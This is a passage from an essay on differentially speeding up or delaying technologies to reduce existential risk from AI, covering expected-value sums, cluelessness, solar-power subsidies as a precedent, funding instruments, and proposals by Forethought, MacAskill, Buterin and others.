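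An assessor can reply that adding up a technology's effects doesn't require labelling it as defensive or not. The assessor does have to say who would use the technology, what those people would do, and how much the risk would change. People could still disagree about the shield, but they would be arguing about how it would affect decisions to attack instead of whether it is defensive. Nielsen recommends regular, independent evaluations from diverse sources, and historical studies of which technologies had surprising effects. He also accepts that some cases, such as fire-resistant building materials, are easy.

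A technology may also have both good and bad uses. Sandberg observes that the aeroplane made bombing possible, and that the effects of genetic engineering are too broad for anyone to survey fully. An assessor can include both kinds of use in *b*. Suppose a forecasting tool would cut the risk from AI by 5 points if regulators were its main users, but raise it by 4 if reckless developers were. With a 60 per cent chance that regulators are the main users, *b* is 1.4 points, and the net gain in the worked sum falls from 0.8 to 0.02. If the supplier could raise that chance to 90 per cent, *b* would be 4.1. For a tool like this, controlling who uses it matters more than making it more accurate.

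### Long arguments and unknown effects

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questions whether people should rely on this kind of calculation. His GiveWell post *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes *sequence thinking* as answering a series of questions with best guesses and accepting whatever follows. In *cluster thinking*, people compare the conclusions of several separate perspectives without combining them into one model. One perspective may be as crude as noticing that similar plans have failed, as discussed in the entry on *sequence vs cluster thinking*. In another GiveWell post, Karnofsky argued that someone can value the far future very highly and still have good reason to choose more certain, short-term ways of helping.

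A long argument may deserve little weight, as a statistical example shows. Suppose the effects of projects like this average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an assessor's estimate of 0.8 points has a standard error of 2 points. The best combined estimate is then 0.8 × 0.25/(0.25 + 4), or about 0.05 points. If the standard error were only 0.5 points, the combined estimate would be 0.4 points. The assessor expects a benefit in both cases, but in the first it is so small that almost any safer project might be better.

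Karnofsky thought the world probably had too few explicit chains of reasoning. They make it easier for other people to find a mistake. *My notes on sequence thinking vs cluster thinking* points out that it is hard even to explain how one has weighed general impressions. A sensible compromise is to calculate the sum, then give it less weight if it depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit or conflicts with several other reasonable perspectives.

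A deeper problem, which philosophers call *cluelessness*, is that the remote effects of an action may be much larger than the ones anybody can foresee. If there is no more reason to expect good remote effects than bad ones, they cancel out in the estimate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has argued that the problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect each. For example, verification of AI agreements could lead to lasting peace or to permanent rule by the two superpowers that operate the system, and nobody has a good way to weigh these possibilities against each other.

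Past attempts to avoid danger have had effects that their supporters did not want. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of campaigners who delayed nuclear power. People still wanted more electricity, so power companies burned more coal. Since inaction also has remote consequences, cluelessness about such consequences is no argument for leaving technology alone.

McAleese favors actions that are very likely to help across a wide range of possible futures, including AI safety research, research on existential risk and efforts to keep the peace. He is less sure about cognitive enhancement, and suggests recruiting more safety researchers or dividing hard problems into smaller ones to get some of the same benefits sooner. This advice is useful, but even an action on his list could speed up AI, because safety research can make AI more reliable and therefore more profitable.

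Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* about what he called second-guessing, which can lead people to back something harmful because of the reaction it may provoke. For example, someone might argue that society will prepare for a dangerous technology only when a serious project to build it is under way, and that a project begun early will take longer because the necessary tools are still primitive. They might conclude that work should start immediately, to give society more time to prepare.

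Small errors can reverse an argument that a harmful project is worthwhile because of the reaction it would provoke. Suppose a project would raise the risk by 2 points but has a 30 per cent chance of provoking laws that cut it by 8. The expected result is a reduction of 0.4 points. If the chance is really 20 per cent, the risk is expected to rise by 0.4 points instead, and hardly anyone could tell these two chances apart in advance. The harm is also more certain than the reaction. The history of nuclear power shows that assessors shouldn't ignore reactions, but they should demand much stronger evidence when a predicted reaction is the only thing that makes a harmful project look good.

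### Ways to estimate the inputs

Asking experts is the most direct method. McAleese cites a 2014 survey on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2040, a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years, and a 75 per cent chance that it would follow within 30. On average, the experts gave an 18 per cent chance that such machines would cause an existential catastrophe. In another survey, the median expert gave 5 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a few very high estimates can raise an average well above the median. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 90, the median is 5 per cent but the average is 13.5.

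Surveys of this kind don't provide *d* or *b*, which are differences between two levels of risk. A better survey would ask each expert to estimate the risk if AI arrived in 2032 and if it arrived in 2037. If the answers were typically 20 and 17.5 per cent, *d* would be 0.5 points. McAleese reached his figure of 1 point by estimating how much progress researchers make in a year. He compared it with a guess that they would need 50 years to remove an initial risk of 50 per cent. Both estimates are his, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for the figure.

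Forecasting questions are better suited to *q* and *a*, because the organisers can later check many of the answers. For example, they might ask whether one country will allow another to install a network monitor in a data centre by the end of 2028. But nobody will see AI arrive both with and without the monitor, so forecasters can't learn from their errors about *b*. In a prediction market on extinction, people who correctly bet that it would happen also couldn't collect their winnings.

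Historical evidence is most useful for estimating *s*, especially for natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on records of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. That is consistent with Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 a century. Estimates of human-made dangers differ much more. The 0.1 per cent a year used in the growth simulation comes from the economist Nicholas Stern and is over 30 times McAleese's total for state risks. Both estimates are consistent with eighty years without a civilisation-ending nuclear war.

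Scenario exercises can reveal effects that a survey would miss, because players have to decide how a government would use a tool. Suppose organisers ran the same AI crisis 20 times, with network monitors available in half the games, and governments agreed on a limit in six of the ten games with monitors and three of the ten without. The players' reasons would help an assessor understand *b*, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Players may also choose differently from real governments because they know that nobody will suffer if they are wrong.

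### Which disagreements matter most

An assessor can find the value at which each input would reverse the result, which avoids a long search for exact figures. The table lists these values for the worked sum, with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | The technology does net harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *q*, chance of acting in time | 0.3 | Below 0.1 |
| *b*, cut in step risk | 4 points | Below 1.3 points |
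| *a*, years by which AI comes forward | 1 | Above 3 |
| *d*, value of a year's preparation | 0.5 points | Above 1.3 points |
| *s*, yearly state risk | 0.1 points | No value reverses it |

The dispute between McAleese and Stern over state risk barely matters here, since using McAleese's 0.003 points lowers the net gain only from 0.8 to 0.7. State risk could be decisive only for a technology that looked harmful, because bringing AI forward would be an advantage if *s* were larger than *d*. McAleese's value for *d* matters more, since it cuts the gain to 0.3. If a lost year were worth even roughly as much as in Gan's model, the technology would be very harmful.

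Several small disagreements can also combine to reverse the result. If *q* is 0.2, *b* is 3, *a* is 1.5, *d* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.05, the technology increases the risk by about 0.4 points, although none of these values would increase it alone.

People can disagree about when AI will arrive, how useful preparation is and how dangerous the present world is, and still agree that a technology that does not speed up AI would reduce the risk. They need only agree that the technology has some chance of arriving in time and that *b* is positive.

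## Changing the order in practice

A technology that would reduce the risk from AI is worth funding only if the funding affects how soon people can use the technology. The two conditions that Sandbrink and colleagues set therefore apply here too. Funders need to be able to predict a technology's effects and influence its timing.

Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, gives mixed evidence on the first condition. Hiram Maxim claimed that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no use in his work and let him publish it. American engineers later used a translation when they designed a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example,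 physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. By these standards, the effects of a monitor for data centres are much easier to predict than those of human enhancement.

On the second condition, Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by a decade or more. But each took a noticeable share of the budget of a superpower competing with a rival, so they are a poor guide to what a foundation could do. People also tend to notice a technology's dangers only once it is hard to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. But Sandberg and his co-authors argued in 2022 that changing the timing can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely, as when clean energy replaces fossil fuels.

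### What public support did for solar power

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a solar module cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. It models the cost using factors such as the price of silicon and the size of the factory, and calculates how much each contributed to the fall. Modules converted 8 per cent of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2 per cent in 2012, and this improvement explains almost a quarter of the decline. A typical factory made about 80,000 modules a year in 2001 and 3.35 million in 2012. In the model, that growth alone cut the cost of labour, electricity and equipment per module by about 63 per cent.

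Policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60 per cent of the overall decline in the cost of solar power, and government research for roughly 30 per cent, according to MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*. Kavlak and colleagues also found that public and private research together were the most important mechanism over the whole period. The two findings are compatible because growing sales gave companies a reason to pay for their own research.

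Several governments contributed. Germany raised its guaranteed price in 2000 and 2004, and its renewables market soon quadrupled, according to MacroPolo (2021). China then subsidised manufacturing. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) reports that China's share of the world's solar cells rose from 14 to 60 per cent between 2006 and 2013, while the world market grew eighteen-fold.

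Module costs fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total output, so the fall from $4.08 to $1.08 took about six doublings, over 11 years. If, without subsidies, output had doubled half as often, modules would have reached the 2012 cost in about 2023.

Nobody knows how much more slowly output would have grown without the subsidies. A model that divides a cost decline among its causes doesn't show this, since companies might have found other customers. It also leaves out luck, including the particular people and events without which solar power might still be expensive. Bradt found that California's subsidies for buyers raised solar adoption by 4 per cent and the number of new installation companies by 9 per cent. These effects are small, but they concern one state's installers rather than the worldwide price of modules. According to ITIF, the acceleration also had a drawback, because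 China's subsidies undermined alternative solar technologies that might have become better than silicon.

Policy very probably brought cheap solar power forward by years. But this took three decades, even though solar panels already worked and factories could improve them in small steps. AI forecasting tools also have these two advantages. A guaranteed market would do little yet for reprogenetics or for brain implants that raise intelligence, because they have neither.

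### The instruments and how they fail

The table gives rough judgements of who can use each instrument and how soon it could have an effect.

| Instrument | Who can use it | How soon it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Governments, foundations, companies | Months for software, often over ten years for laboratory science |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Governments and large foundations | Months to a few years if the science is nearly ready |
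| Regulation and moratoria | Legislatures and regulators, sometimes funders | At once when in force, but often after years of negotiation |
| Reserved data and computing power | AI companies, cloud providers, governments | Weeks to months |
| Early adoption | Ministries and public agencies | Months, depending on procurement and security checks |

*Research grants* suit work that no company would pay for, but they can be very slow. Quartz's *Embracing failure will help us fund climate-saving technology* reports that the chance of a patent citing a scientific article peaks as long as 15 years after publication. Grants can also displace other funding. Suppose a field needs another $50 million of research and its funders spend $10 million a year. A $5 million grant would bring the result forward by six months. If other funders withdrew $4 million in response, the gain would be about five weeks.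 If funders already spent $1 billion a year, the grant would bring the result forward by less than two days, even if no one withdrew money.

With *prizes and purchase commitments*, the funder promises to pay for a result. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, cost about $12 billion and included orders for vaccines that regulators had not yet approved. The Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *COVID lessons for climate change* attributes the programme's success to using the money to build on years of promising research. Such promises fail if the funder can't specify the result. A funder can easily count doses of an approved vaccine, but a company could meet a target for "better decisions" without improving any decisions.

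Companies also have to believe that government support will last. Nemet (2007) found that firms invest too little in clean energy when they doubt it. But if support lasts too long, the companies that receive it can capture the policy, since they have good reason to lobby for more. *An evolving risk perspective for policy instrument choice* recommends guaranteed prices for small, new markets and more caution as those markets grow. Germany eventually replaced its fixed solar prices with auctions.

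*Regulation and moratoria* work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce, according to Sandberg's comparison of past bans. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. Reproductive cloning has stayed rare mainly because few people want it. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code. None of the bans Sandberg examined was fully effective. The most capable AI models need large data centres, which helps regulators, but demand for the models is very high and no single authority controls them all.

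A restriction can also move the work elsewhere. In 1996, Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders continued to support it, and some states paid for it to keep scientists from leaving. *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers facing American tariffs shifted production to places the tariffs did not cover. American panel prices rose relative to those elsewhere, and employment in the American solar industry fell.

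*Reserved data and computing power* could take effect quickly in AI because the owner only has to reassign what it already has, but the owner can take them back just as quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received that share.

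*Early adoption* by governments gives developers revenue, realistic problems to work on and a customer that others trust. It usually fails because the government buys the wrong product. A ministry with a five-year contract might still be using an obsolete forecasting program even though better ones are free, and its supplier would resist any change.

### Speeding up helpful AI applications

*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) gives two reasons to concentrate on speeding up helpful AI applications rather than delaying dangerous ones. First, it is more cooperative, because nearly everyone can support a better negotiation tool, while trying to delay a technology creates conflict with people who want it. Second, it is easier, because one group can build a useful application alone but can't stop every company from pursuing a dangerous one.

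Forethought does not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades. Its main paper puts the likely gain at weeks or months for applications that companies already want, and at many months or even years for those that are less profitable or harder to imagine. Even a short gain could make a protection arrive before the dangerous capability it guards against. Suppose the protection is expected three months after the danger, and the gap between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one year. The protection then has about a 40 per cent chance of arriving first, and bringing it forward by six months raises that to 60 per cent. If the standard deviation were five years, the same six months would raise the chance only from 48 to 52 per cent.

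Forethought names four levers:

- **Data and evaluation.** Developers could collect examples of what they want an AI to do, such as identified errors in past decisions, or researchers' working notes. A good test of performance can speed up progress because developers can train a model against it automatically.
- **Scaffolding.** A better scaffold can make an existing model useful for a task before the next generation of models arrives. The work may soon be obsolete but still help during a critical period.
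- **Allocation of computing power.** As AI takes over research, the choice of which problems get computing power will increasingly decide which advance first. Supporters would therefore try to persuade company leaders and officials in advance.
- **Adoption.** A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a trusted brand before an institution will use it.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider several ways this could fail. Companies might have done the same work anyway, or reduce their own spending in response. Later AI might make the work very easy to repeat, and a new kind of model might make it irrelevant, as deep learning did with older translation software. They suggest choosing applications that companies neglect, aiming for near-term effects, and preferring good datasets to scaffolds that suit only one model.

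They expect a negotiation tool to have little effect on when advanced AI arrives. It might attract investment to AI in general, but it would also draw talented people away from more central AI research. They are less confident about tools that automate research, since methods that work in one field may spread to others.

Another option is to back a safer way of building AI instead of a particular application. For example, a system made from language models that communicate in readable text may be easier to supervise than one trained as a single unit. Later developers might build on whichever approach is ahead, so early support could have a lasting effect. But competing with the largest companies' preferred approach would be expensive, and success might speed up AI development in general.

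Forethought suggests about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already focus on such applications. Its argument is strong for neglected tools with a clear use. However, the difficulty of delaying dangerous AI doesn't mean helpful tools alone will make it safe.

### Restricting some AI and encouraging the rest

The philosopher William MacAskill would combine the two approaches. His Forethought proposal, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, responds to plans to let only an international project train the most powerful models. He objects that such a monopoly would stop outside companies from building the most helpful AI as well as the most dangerous. He would limit the monopoly to training runs that both use more than a set amount of computing power and aim at AI that can do AI research, design chips or produce other potentially catastrophic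 technologies. He singles out AI research because he thinks automating it would probably set off an intelligence explosion.

Companies could still train other large models, either with a licence or under a law that prohibits certain abilities. Only a handful of companies can afford training on this scale, so inspectors could test models during training or even work inside the companies. Governments would also use grants, prizes, purchase commitments or direct development to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and education.

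MacAskill thinks companies would accept this more readily than a general ban, and that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could share the benefits. He admits that a third party might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things. A reader asked how anyone would clearly define AI that can do AI research. MacAskill replies in the note that laws against fraud also work without an exact definition. But fraud is rarely a by-product of honest business, whereas an AI that writes excellent software for a hospital can probably write software for AI research too. His plan is most convincing for tools that don't need strong programming ability.

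Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, trusts central control less. *Beyond Defensive Technology* credits him with *defensive acceleration*, or def/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include cleaner indoor air, secure software and Community Notes, all of which can help without a powerful authority in charge. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their own programme as def/acc applied to AI, with more emphasis on existential risks. Buterin is also open to restrictions, and wrote in January 2025 that if milder measures seemed inadequate, he would favour building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

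### Whether only a halt would buy enough time

Others think that helpful tools can't make up for a lack of time. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that current methods would produce a superintelligence nobody could control, and they called for an international halt. If controlling such a system takes decades of research, building a forecasting tool six months sooner will achieve little unless it helps people agree to stop. Someone who expects AI companies to solve the problem with a few more years of work has much less reason to prefer a halt over better tools.

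McAleese thinks delaying AI by another year might reduce total risk even if other dangerous technologies weren't delayed, because AI is probably the most dangerous of them. But he argues against waiting for centuries, since other new technologies would eventually add more danger each year than alignment research removed.

Governments could limit how quickly companies expand a technology, rather than halting it or leaving its pace unrestricted. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a regulator adjusts the limit as it learns whether the technology is harmful. Slower expansion would also allow more time for safety research and new laws, which matters most if harms become harder to repair as the technology spreads.

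A slowdown can make a catastrophe more likely if the dangerous systems are already running. In Gan's model, a ceiling on the monthly risk raises the total chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points if safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes. The company has to spend so much longer under the ceiling that the smaller monthly risks add up to more. This result depends partly on how the model measures risk, but it supports stopping before anyone runs such systems, or making sure that safety research is productive before relying on a slowdown.

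### Who funds this work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned to grant $2–4 million in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Applications closed on 8 July. One of the advisers who recommend grants is Benson-Tilsen, who supports reprogenetics but is sceptical of brain emulation, mainly because he considers it dangerous. At $200,000 per researcher per year, the round would pay for 10 to 20 researchers for one year. That could matter for a neglected laboratory problem, but the start-up Preventive alone has raised at least seven times as much.

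Epistemic and coordination tools have attracted both charitable and public money. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation ran a 12-week fellowship on AI for human reasoning, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £50 million programme, Scaling Trust, to help AI agents negotiate and cooperate securely. The AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025.

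These sums can pay for prototypes, tests and datasets. They are far smaller than Operation Warp Speed's budget, although software needs no clinical trials or vaccine factories. A government that wanted to follow MacAskill's plan could start with a modest purchase commitment for a tool whose performance outsiders can measure.

### When to stop or change course

Funders should decide before the first payment what would make them stop funding. Otherwise, staff and recipients will find reasons to continue. Companies will also invest more confidently if they know the conditions in advance.

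A funder has the clearest reason to stop when others have begun to pay for the same work. If a large company announces a similar product, or other donors withdraw about as much as the grant adds, the grant no longer affects when the technology arrives. The funder could then move to a part that companies still neglect, such as independent testing. If a new general model performs as well as a specialised tool on fresh problems, the funder should stop paying for the scaffold but may want to keep the dataset and the tests.

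Repeated delays are a warning sign. Suppose a project was five years from first use when the grant began and is still five years away two years later. Unless forecasts of advanced AI have moved back too, the project is less likely to arrive in time, and the funder should recalculate its net effect. The funder should also do this if most of the tool's users turn out to be AI developers, or if the researchers the project trains keep leaving to build stronger models.

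Other signs are reasons to try a different approach. If officials have a tool but never consult it, training or a better interface may help more than further research. If a moratorium has moved the work to another country or into secret laboratories, its supporters should work on monitoring or a wider agreement. If a small group starts using a coordination tool to take power from everyone else, the funder should withdraw its support immediately, however well the tool works.
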